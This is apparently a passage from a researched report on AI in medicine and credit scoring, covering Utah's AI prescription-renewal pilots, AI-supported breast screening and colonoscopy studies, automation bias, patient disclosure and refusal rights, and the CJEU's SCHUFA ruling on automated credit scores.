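It also agreed not to discipline the doctor whose name appears on a renewal, as long as the doctor only lends their name, relying on the AI, and has no direct contact with the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes this doctor as "an accountable practitioner behind every order". Under the signed terms, however, the doctor would be held accountable mainly through malpractice suits, which the waiver does not affect, and much less by the regulator that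 can take away a doctor's licence.

### Human review that loosens in stages

Under the original agreement, a doctor had to approve every renewal for the first 250 patients in advance. Doctors would then review renewals for the next 1,000 patients after the fact, and finally a monthly sample of 5–10%. The state has since made the first threshold stricter. Each group of drugs now advances separately, once pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the Office has given its approval. Doctronic's drug list has at least nine groups, such as cardiovascular drugs and mental health drugs. If the state counts by those groups, doctors will check at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance. But a group could still advance based mainly on its most common drugs, such as statins and lisinopril in the cardiovascular group, with hardly any renewals checked for a less common drug such as hydralazine.

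Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the most recent clear account of the pilot's progress, reported that it was still in the first phase after seven months. In July the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The agreement ran until October 2026, and the Office had to decide whether to extend it. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still covered Doctronic among the state's pilots on 9 October.

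Nolla's AI has a harder task than Doctronic's because no doctor has diagnosed the patient and chosen a drug. The state has therefore limited what it may treat and prescribe. The AI may treat only milder acne in adults, using products applied to the skin, such as tretinoin and azelaic acid. It may not prescribe pills, and it must block or refer anyone who is pregnant or breastfeeding. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes the stages of review. The table compares them with those for Doctronic and for Legion Health, whose AI renews prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs (TechRepublic, *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*).

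| Pilot | Doctor approves in advance | Doctor reviews afterwards | Later checks | Agreement with doctors needed to advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients; now 250 prescriptions in each drug group | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% each month | No figure in the signed agreement |
| Legion | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Monthly sample | Over 98%, then over 99% |
| Nolla | First 100 patients | Up to the 500th patient | Weekly sample | At least 95%, and no missed safety stops |

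The Office's own account of the Nolla pilot differs in some details. In that account, two doctors approve each early prescription, and the final sample is monthly and covers at least 10% of cases.

### The first five months of results

The state published early results for Doctronic in May. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, about the other 9%. They judged 69% of the referrals appropriate and 31% overcautious. Neither TechTarget nor Fierce Healthcare gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. For every 100 requests, the percentages work out as follows:

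| | AI recommended renewal | AI referred to a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 72 | 28 |
| First reviewer agreed | about 66 | about 19 |
| First reviewer disagreed | about 6 | about 9 |

The AI and the first doctor therefore agreed on about 85% of requests. When they disagreed, the AI was usually more cautious than the doctor.

A second doctor reviewed the renewals that the first had not approved and usually agreed with the AI. This raised the share of recommended renewals that at least one doctor found appropriate from 91% to 97%. The second review could only raise the figure, because it excluded the renewals that the first doctor had approved. Second reviewers would probably have questioned some of those too. Both figures are below the 98% that Legion needs to leave its first stage, although the two companies may not measure agreement in the same way.

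Agreement of this kind shows that the AI usually reaches the same conclusion as a doctor from the same facts, but not that the facts were complete, because the reviewers judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. For example, a patient may have felt dizzy since her dose went up without connecting it with the tablets. If the chatbot doesn't ask about dizziness, the reviewer sees no problem and approves the renewal, and the case counts as a success. Automation bias could also raise agreement, since the doctor sees the AI's recommendation before forming an opinion. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, and the state has since started an independent evaluation.

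Agreement between a doctor and an AI also doesn't measure health outcomes, since both can approve a renewal that later damages someone's kidneys. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported that neither Doctronic nor the public had told the office of any serious safety incident. The lack of reports is stronger evidence against sudden, obvious harm than against slow harm, which a patient might never trace to a renewal.

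### What 250 cases can miss

A small sample may also contain no cases of a rare serious error, so even perfect reviewers could miss it. If such an error occurs at random in a fraction *p* of renewals, the chance of seeing at least one in *n* cases is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to Nolla's 100 patients, to one of Doctronic's drug groups and to nine groups combined.

| True rate of serious errors | 100 cases | 250 cases | 2,250 cases |
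|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 92% | over 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 22% | 89% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 2.5% | 20% |

If 1 in 1,000 prescriptions had a serious error, there would be a 78% chance that a drug group's 250 supervised prescriptions contained none. Doctors would need to check about 3,000 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing one. If they find none in 250, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 1.2%. At 100,000 renewals a year, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 100 serious errors. The later monthly checks of 10% of renewals would include about ten of these over the year, so they could well reveal the problem, but only after the patients had received the drugs.

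None of this shows that the AI is more dangerous than ordinary practice. Doctors also make mistakes, and the Office argues that busy clinics often process refill requests in a queue, with little attention to the individual patient. The most useful comparison would be between the AI's serious errors and those of an ordinary clinic, but this is not yet possible because national data on how closely doctors look at each refill are limited.

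### The medical board's request to stop

In a letter on 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter. They complained that they had learned of the pilot only after its launch, and argued that every refill needs a new clinical assessment because patients may otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The American College of Physicians argued similarly, adding that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a condition is getting worse.

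Much of this dispute is about what a clinician would notice that the AI would not. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, says in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that a patient who comes in for a renewal may mention a headache or a rash, and a clinician then works out whether the drug caused it. Drug Topics (2026) quotes the point that Doctronic's AI cannot measure the blood pressure of a patient who wants more lisinopril, but a pharmacist can.

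The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials said medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and a licensed doctor was approving every renewal. They also reminded the members that the board's role is advisory and such letters should come out of public meetings. The doctors' approval was a good answer to the claim that patients were already in danger. But doctors will stop approving every renewal once the first phase ends, and the board objected above all to renewals without a doctor.

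Surescripts shows which drugs a pharmacy dispensed, but it doesn't reliably show blood pressure readings, a new diagnosis of kidney disease, a recent pregnancy or a specialist's instruction to stop a drug. In its May memo, the Office argued that other prescribers often lack this information too. Utah pharmacists, for example, may already give an emergency refill using only the pharmacy's own file. The Office conceded, however, that a pharmacist sees the customer face to face, and that a patient's history matters most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic's service covers.

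The objections changed the pilot. The state removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and butalbital, a headache drug, from it. For blood thinners such as apixaban, the Office proposed that the AI ask about signs of bleeding before each refill and send any patient who reports one to a doctor. It also proposed a mandatory doctor's visit around day 90. The board now has a working group that meets regularly with the Office.

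### Liability and gradual expansion

Michelle Mello, the Stanford professor who warned that insurers' systems could repeat past wrongful denials, wrote in *JAMA Health Forum* in March that the Doctronic agreement left unclear how far the company would be accountable if the AI's prescribing errors injured patients. Two months later the Office found clauses in Doctronic's terms of service that supported her concern. The company said it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Someone who renews one drug every month pays $24 in six months, so the cap would normally be $200.

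The Office proposed that Doctronic delete the malpractice clause and lift the cap for renewals. The state now bars companies in its pilots from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm, and requires them to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or self-insure. Doctronic already had such insurance, so it is unclear why its terms included the clause.

Mello also warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor substantially changes a tool after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny again. Doctronic's two founders have discussed such changes. Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests, given how often reviewers found it overcautious. Matt Pavelle hopes to add injectable drugs once the system has proved safe. The state has said it is in no hurry to make the system less cautious.

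Utah's wider programme is growing quickly, with pilots for acne and physical therapy and about 40 more proposals under review. Each company needs its own agreement, so this growth gets at least some scrutiny. Updates to a system that has already passed its supervised phase are more worrying. If Doctronic loosened the settings after doctors had checked 250 prescriptions, the results would describe a version that no longer existed. Restarting the count after every major change would fix this, but it would delay improvements as well as mistakes.

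### Licensing clinical AI and the FDA's role

Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks Utah has in effect given a medical licence to something that is not human. He doesn't oppose AI prescribing, but argues in *Health Affairs* for a licensing framework with common standards that systems must meet before practising. Legislators in several states, including Iowa and Idaho, have introduced bills to license AI medical services.

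Utah is considering the idea too. In State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, officials list four possible long-term models:

- AI works in collaboration with a doctor and under the doctor's oversight.
- AI earns a licence much as a doctor does, with training that the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates, a "digital residency" that the state monitors, and continuing enforcement by the licensing division.
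- Companies prove their systems in structured clinical trials.
- Regulators monitor each system throughout its life for bias, declining accuracy and harm to patients.

A licence would suit software well partly because an examiner can test a system on thousands of simulated patients, including rare emergencies that 250 real renewals would probably never contain. But an update can change an AI overnight, much faster than a doctor's abilities change. A licence would therefore have to cover a particular version, and continued monitoring would be necessary whichever of the other models the state chose.

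The FDA has not intervened so far. It regulates medical devices, including some software, while the states regulate the practice of medicine, and Doctronic considers its AI part of the practice of medicine. In January the agency told Politico that the pilot fell outside its purview. By July it had signalled that it didn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Some experts believe the FDA should oversee what Doctronic is doing, and the company's executives would not say whether they had sought the agency's permission. The lack of FDA involvement is also a problem for Utah's licensing model, which relies on the agency to evaluate the AI's training.

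### What patients know and what they can choose

Consent is more explicit in the Doctronic pilot than in much ordinary care, where it is unclear whether a doctor must mention AI at all. Patients learn about the AI before it asks about their prescription, and they must agree to take part. But the pilot agreement does not require Doctronic to tell them how often doctors disagreed with the AI, what information the AI lacks without their medical records, or whether a doctor will check a renewal before it takes effect. Doctors could soon check some drugs beforehand and not others, even when a patient renews them on the same day.

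A patient can refuse the AI without losing the service. She can ask for a human doctor at any point without giving a reason, and the state says this consultation is free. But the doctor works for Doctronic and may never have met her. If the AI declines to renew her prescription, a doctor takes over the case, so the AI's refusal is not final. A pharmacist who doubts a renewal can also send it to a Doctronic doctor.

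A patient has less assurance of learning why the AI made a decision. Doctronic promises to log every decision point for review, but the agreement exempts its AI from Utah's telehealth requirement to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient. Other privacy and records laws still apply.

Much of the case for the pilot is that it improves access to care, which supports autonomy by giving people more options. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and all but five counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas. People have told the Office that they value being able to use the chatbot at any hour and in a range of languages.

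Because of these benefits, the Office rejected a rule that would have required Doctronic to obtain medical records or arrange a video visit before any renewal. The rule would have excluded some of the people with the most to gain. The Office instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or take a free visit with a doctor, and ask patients who decline both to explain why. Patients can still decide for themselves, but to weigh the decision properly they need to know what the AI would miss without the records or a visit.

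How much patients gain is still uncertain. Pavelle cites an estimate that failure to take medicines as prescribed causes 125,000 deaths a year in the United States, and attributes about 30% of the problem to the difficulty of getting a prescription. That share includes people who cannot afford the drug, whom a quicker renewal would not help. About three months into the pilot, the Office had no robust evidence of benefit and had scheduled most outcome measures for the later phases. It may therefore have to decide whether to end the doctors' advance approval without yet knowing how many more patients are taking their medicine.

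## AI advice to doctors and what patients are told about it

Utah's prescribing pilots are unusual because they aim to take the doctor out of individual decisions. More often, software advises a doctor, who then decides. It may mark a suspicious area on a scan, highlight a growth during a bowel examination or suggest a diagnosis in text. Formally this is decision support, but how much the doctor decides in practice depends on whether they would notice a mistake in the advice. The patient may not know that the doctor received advice from software.

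### Breast screening with AI in Sweden

The strongest result in AI's favour comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of breast screening with nearly 106,000 women in southwest Sweden. Normally two radiologists read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe what changed for half of the women:

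1. Software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of scans at each level.
2. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.
3. The radiologists could see the score. For scans that scored 8 or more, they looked at the plain images first and then at the software's marks on suspicious areas.
4. The radiologists decided whom to call back for tests, with instructions to recall the riskiest 1% unless the alarm was obviously false.

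Radiologists screening for breast cancer found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and AI reduced their reading by 44%, according to Sánchez's review of the field, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026). The final results, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), show that screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

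The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This difference could be due to chance, since the data fit anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and they did.

Finding more cancers does not always benefit patients, because some would never have caused harm. Among the first 80,000 women, radiologists found 41 more cancers in the AI group, and 22 of these were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. The trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis. It also used one AI system and one reading centre, where most radiologists were experienced.

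A radiologist still looked at every scan, but the software largely determined whether a second one did too. The average number of readings per woman fell from 2.1 to 1.2. The second reading would not have been fully independent, because in this region the second radiologist normally sees the first one's assessment. On average, women in the AI group had better screening even though fewer doctors were involved.

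Hospitals can also add AI without giving up any human opinions. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. The AI could send a scan to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This worked better than conventional reading, but it does not relieve a shortage of radiologists.

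### Whether doctors lose skill by using AI

If software is switched off or misses something, the patient depends on the doctor's unaided skill. The best evidence on whether that skill declines comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, software that highlights growths on the screen raised this share from 40.4% to 54.8%.

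In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced it in late 2021. After its introduction, the centres used AI only on some days. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

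The study cannot show that AI caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may find fewer adenomas, and different patients may have fewer to find. On days with AI, detection was 25.3%, also below the earlier level, although the difference was not statistically significant. Deskilling could explain that only if the software failed to make up for the lost skill, whereas a change in patients or workload could have affected detection both with and without AI. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against blaming AI alone.

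A newer trial found no loss of skill among 13 Norwegian doctors across 5,013 colonoscopies performed before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The Norwegian figures count examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so the levels are not comparable with the Polish ones.

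| Share of examinations with a finding | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps while they had AI. After adjustment for differences between patients, their performance was neither better nor worse after AI was removed than before they had it. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a fall of up to 24% in the odds of finding a polyp. A loss as large as the 31% fall estimated in the Polish study therefore seems unlikely among them, but a smaller one is possible. The Norwegian measure also excludes growths under 5 mm, which are among those AI helps doctors find, so it could miss a decline in detecting them.

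### When the advice is wrong

Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested how doctors respond to bad advice from a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. They recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. Half of the doctors received unaltered suggestions, while the other half received suggestions in which the researchers had planted serious errors for three of the cases. About 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

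Reviewers who did not know which advice the doctors had received scored the doctors' reasoning at 84.9% with the unaltered suggestions and 73.3% with the flawed ones. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points. The scores cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors affected only those three cases, the gap in them was about 28 points.

Because the trial had no group without AI, some of the gap may reflect good advice that the second group did not get rather than harm from the bad advice. The trial also had no untrained group, so it shows that training did not fully protect these doctors, but not whether it helped. In practice, doctors would probably see serious errors in fewer than half of their cases.

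Sánchez describes two smaller experiments that measured doctors against their own unaided or correctly advised performance:

- **Wrong suggestions.** Twenty-seven radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of the most experienced fell from 82% to 46%, and that of the least experienced from 80% to 20%.
- **Missed cancers.** Ten British screening readers looked at scans with and without AI. In cases where the AI had missed a cancer, their typical detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

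The second experiment is especially relevant to screening, where a low score or an unmarked scan can reassure the radiologist. MASAI's good overall results already include any harm from such reassurance, but a woman whose cancer the software scores as low risk could still be worse off than if two radiologists had read her scan without the software.

Doctors can also harm patients by ignoring good advice. In a trial with 50 doctors, also in Sánchez's review, those with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% on complex cases, and those without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why access helped so little, but a patient would have benefited if the doctors had recognised when the model was right.

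Better presentation may help doctors tell good advice from bad. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors with AI training could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half. However, the traffic light only helps if the other models detect the error. If all of the models make the same mistake, the light would make wrong advice look reliable.

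When a doctor adopts a planted error that they would otherwise have avoided, the software has in effect made the decision, although the doctor remains responsible. American malpractice law may not encourage doctors to rely on their own judgment. Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, describe a "double bind" in which doctors can be liable both for following harmful AI advice and for ignoring helpful advice. In England, the body that handles negligence claims against the National Health Service has received its first claims that name AI as a possible factor.

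Sánchez endorses the proposal that doctors record why they accepted or rejected an AI recommendation, giving reasons other than the fact that the software made it. Patients could then examine or dispute those reasons. The software's own explanation is a poor substitute, because many systems generate explanations after making a prediction, and these may not reflect how the system reached it. A persuasive explanation can also make doctors trust the software more without making them better at spotting errors.

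### Whether patients must be told

Women in the MASAI trial learned about it from their invitation letters and text reminders, and could opt out at the appointment and have standard screening instead. In Poland, an ethics committee waived the consent requirement for the trial behind the colonoscopy study, partly because the software was an approved device in routine use. The software switched on or off automatically according to the date.

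The main argument for telling patients about AI's role is that it is material information under the reasonable-patient standard. *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (Mello, Char and Xu, 2025) applies this standard to AI tools. The use of AI seems to be material if many patients would decline a service or ask more questions on learning that AI was involved.

A woman waiting for a mammogram result will probably assume that a doctor looked at her scan. If software alone read it and cleared her, not telling her leaves her with a false belief about her care. The argument for telling her about the AI is weaker if a radiologist examines the scan carefully and also sees the AI's result. If a radiologist reads the scan without AI, a reasonable patient might also want to know that her hospital does not use it, because the MASAI trial suggests that AI helps to catch more cancers.

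The opposing view is that doctors have never told patients about every tool they use. They rarely mention software that interprets heart tracings, formulas that classify risk, or the online medical reference UpToDate, although all of these affect treatment. The Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care* summarises Mello and colleagues' concern that a duty to disclose every AI tool would be impractical, overwhelm patients and erode trust. The legal scholar I. Glenn Cohen concluded in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that existing US doctrine generally does not make doctors liable for failing to mention AI that helped them form a recommendation. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, took a similar view in Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025) but noted exceptions.

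The comparison with older tools works best when a radiologist reads the scan with AI, because it assumes that a doctor weighs the output and can reject it. That assumption is false if software reads the scan alone, and doubtful if the radiologist has 30 seconds per scan and nearly always follows the score. The same program could therefore require disclosure to patients in one clinic but not in another, depending on how each clinic uses it.

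In an article for Relias Media, Kusterbeck quotes an expert who would involve patients more as the AI becomes riskier, but who warns that a long consent process can confuse patients and interfere with care. The information also needs to be useful to the patient. A woman who learns before her appointment that software will read her scan can ask for a radiologist, but if she learns it from the small print of her result, it is too late for her to choose.

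Hospitals could satisfy a broad duty to tell patients about AI by adding a sentence to the forms they sign on arrival, but this would protect the hospital more than the patient. Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* criticises such "front-door consent" because patients rarely read or understand the forms, and must accept them or go without care at that clinic.

### Refusing AI and asking for a second opinion

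Knowing that AI is being used is of limited value to patients who cannot refuse it. The philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argue in *The right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning by artificial intelligence* (2020) that patients should be able to refuse the use of AI in their diagnosis and treatment planning. They give three reasons: doctors help patients form preferences and act on them, AI can be biased and opaque, and patients may reasonably worry about what AI will do to health care and society.

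The third reason is the most distinctive because it doesn't depend on the AI being inaccurate. A patient can object to a system that outperforms her doctor, just as she can refuse a treatment that would help her. In the mammogram example, a woman could refuse a reading by AI alone and have a radiologist read her scan instead. If the hospital normally uses a radiologist with AI, she could have two radiologists read it, as women who opted out of MASAI did. She should then know that unassisted screening missed about 26% of cancers in that trial and AI-supported screening about 20%. If a radiologist would have read her scan without AI anyway, the right to refuse AI makes no difference.

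A right to refuse AI also burdens other patients. If a hospital uses AI because it has too few radiologists, each refusal takes a radiologist's time away from other scans. Hospitals could easily honour the right while few patients used it and there were still enough staff to read scans without AI. Patients could later be unable to use it in practice if hospitals employed fewer radiologists or if radiologists became less skilled at reading scans without AI. A legislature that wanted to guarantee the right would have to pay for extra radiologists who could do so.

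A right to a second opinion is less demanding because it applies only when a patient doubts a result. Ploug and Holm (2023) defend this right in *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, but they argue that the second opinion need not come from a doctor, since another independent AI system might be enough. That could satisfy a patient who is mainly worried about accuracy, but not one who wants to discuss the result with a person or who objects to AI altogether.

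A second opinion is much more useful when it is independent of the first. Suppose two readers each miss 20% of cancers. Both will miss the same cancer only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2) if their misses are unrelated, but 20% of the time if the second always agrees with the first. Real readers fall in between because some cancers are hard for everyone to see. A second radiologist who has seen the AI's score may add little, and a second AI trained on similar data may repeat the first one's mistakes. A useful right for the woman with the mammogram would therefore be to have her scan read by a radiologist who has not yet seen any earlier result.

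Both proposals have a practical problem. A woman who wrongly receives an all-clear has no apparent reason to question it. Even a generous right to a second opinion would mostly help people with a worrying result or persistent symptoms, so programmes have to find most missed cancers through their own checks.

### How disclosure affects trust

Patients generally want to know if AI influences their care, and many are uneasy about it. In a Pew Research Center survey of about 11,000 US adults in December 2022, 60% said they would be uncomfortable if their health care provider relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatment. Few people had used ChatGPT by then, so attitudes may have changed. The question was also about a provider relying on AI, which sounds more worrying than consulting it.

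In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Moritz Reis, Florian Reis and Wilfried Kunde (2024) showed 2,280 people identical medical advice in imagined consultations. They told each participant that the advice came from a doctor, from AI, or from a doctor with AI. Participants who believed AI was involved, even with a doctor, rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic, and were less willing to follow it.

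Since the advice was the same, its quality cannot explain the loss of trust. Disclosure could lead some patients to reject good advice, which supports Mello and colleagues' concern. But the participants were not discussing their own health with a doctor they knew, and the label gave them no information about accuracy. A doctor can explain more, for example that a radiologist examined the scan and that AI support helped to find more cancers in a large trial. Lower trust is also appropriate when a system has not been properly tested. A hospital that hid its use of AI to keep patients' trust would be shaping their beliefs to get their agreement, which is hard to reconcile with informed consent.

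### Disclosure laws in California and Texas

Some US states have passed specific disclosure laws rather than rely on general consent law. California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies when clinics, hospitals and doctors' offices use generative AI to produce messages to patients about their clinical information. Each message must state that AI generated it and explain how to reach a human health care provider. Administrative messages, such as appointment reminders, are exempt, as are messages that a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed.

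Texas law goes further by covering AI used in medical decisions. SB 1188, in force since September 2025, allows practitioners to use AI for diagnosis and treatment recommendations, but they must review the records it creates and tell patients that they use it. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (HB 149), in force since January 2026, requires providers to disclose AI used in relation to a health service or treatment by the day care begins, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency.

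In California, AB 3030 would not require anyone to tell the woman with the mammogram that image-reading software had scored her scan. It would apply only if generative AI wrote the message giving her result and no provider reviewed it. A provider who skims the message and clicks "send" might count as having reviewed it, although automation bias makes such a review unreliable. In Texas, a radiologist who used AI to diagnose her would have to tell her, but a general notice might be enough, and she might not learn whether the AI had changed the result.

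None of these laws gives the patient a right to refuse the AI or to have a second doctor read the scan. AB 3030 comes closest, since its notice must explain how to contact a person.

### Value judgments inside a recommendation

A recommendation can be accurate and still be wrong for a patient, because ranking treatments requires a decision about what counts as a good outcome. In *Computer knows best?*, the bioethicist Rosalind McDougall (2019) examined IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that ranked cancer treatments. If such a system ranks options by how long patients survive, its ranking places more value on longer life than on other goals, such as fewer side effects. McDougall warned that such fixed and hidden values could return medicine to paternalism, with the computer instead of the doctor determining what is best for the patient.

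Suppose a man with advanced cancer can expect to live 30 months with treatment A, which causes constant nausea, or 24 months with treatment B, which is milder. A system that ranks treatments by survival would recommend A. But A is better for him only if he values a month on A at more than 80% of a month on B (24 ÷ 30). If nausea would make each month worth only 60% as much to him, 30 months on A would be worth the same as 18 months on B, and he would be better off with the 24 months B offers. The recommendation can therefore go against what he wants even if both survival forecasts are correct.

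The same is true of software that only reads scans. Somebody has to decide how suspicious a scan must look before a woman is called back, and a lower threshold finds more cancers but also causes more false alarms. Among the first 80,000 women in the MASAI trial, radiologists with AI recalled about 2.5 women without cancer for each cancer they found, compared with about 3 without AI. Some women would accept many more false alarms to avoid a missed cancer, while others dread an unnecessary biopsy.

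Developers also make a value judgment when they choose what a system should predict. Sánchez describes a widely used US algorithm that selected patients for extra care by using past health spending as a stand-in for illness. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm left out many Black patients. A doctor who saw only the scores could not have noticed this. In a simulation, predicting illness directly raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

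The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci (2019) replied to McDougall that evidence-based advice is different from a decision. A doctor and patient can read a ranking of treatments by survival and still choose the second option. Doctors also have value judgments of their own. The reply is fair if the doctor knows what the ranking measures and has time to discuss it, but weaker if the doctor assumes the top option is best, as automation bias may lead doctors to do, and presents it to the patient as the medical recommendation.

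McDougall proposes "value-flexible" AI, which could adjust its ranking of treatments to a patient's goals. In shared decision-making, the doctor contributes medical knowledge and the patient contributes what matters to them. The doctor of the man with cancer would therefore ask about his priorities before showing him a ranking. He would see the likely survival, side effects and time in hospital for each option, including no further treatment. He and the doctor could then change the weight given to each outcome and see whether the order changed. Such a tool would need good data on how patients feel and function during treatment, which many cancer trials record less completely than survival. Without those data, the doctor would have to tell him that the software cannot predict which option would give him the best quality of life.

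## Credit scores in Europe: the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet rulings

A European bank that receives a loan application often asks a credit agency how likely the applicant is to repay. In Germany the agency is usually SCHUFA, a private company that collects data from more than 10,000 businesses, including banks, phone providers and insurers, according to IamExpat's *What are the new changes to Germany's SCHUFA credit score system?* SCHUFA has records on more than 68 million people, according to the law firm PwC Legal. Landlords and phone companies also check these records.

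SCHUFA produces a credit score by placing the applicant in a group of people with similar characteristics and assuming she will behave as they did. If 93 out of 100 people in the group repaid their loans, her estimated chance of repaying is 93%, whatever she herself would do. SCHUFA sends the score to the bank, which accepts or refuses the application.

Because two companies share this work, each could disclaim responsibility for the result. SCHUFA could say that it only supplied a number and the bank decided, while the bank could say that it followed the number without knowing how SCHUFA had calculated it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) addressed this problem in two rulings, in 2023 and 2025.

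### Article 22 of the GDPR

Both rulings interpret the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's own examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The CJEU treats the article as a general prohibition, so a company can break it even if nobody objects. There are three exceptions:

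- **Contract.** The decision is necessary for entering into or carrying out a contract between the person and a company that controls the data.
- **Law.** EU or national law authorises the decision and contains suitable safeguards.
- **Consent.** The person has explicitly agreed.

A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least offer human intervention, a chance for people to state their view, and a way to contest the decision. The CJEU expects the same safeguards in any national law that authorises automated decisions. Other articles of the GDPR require companies to tell people when a decision is automated and to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved".

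### The SCHUFA ruling

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, began when a lender refused a loan to a woman the court calls OQ after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but cited trade secrecy in refusing to say which factors it had used or how it had weighted them. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

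The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in June 2020, and she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether calculating a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

The CJEU said yes, and found that SCHUFA's scoring met each of the article's conditions:

1. The word "decision" is broad enough to include the result of a calculation about someone's ability to pay.
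2. SCHUFA's calculation is automated.
3. The score significantly affects the applicant, because the Wiesbaden court had found that a low one leads the bank to refuse in almost all cases.

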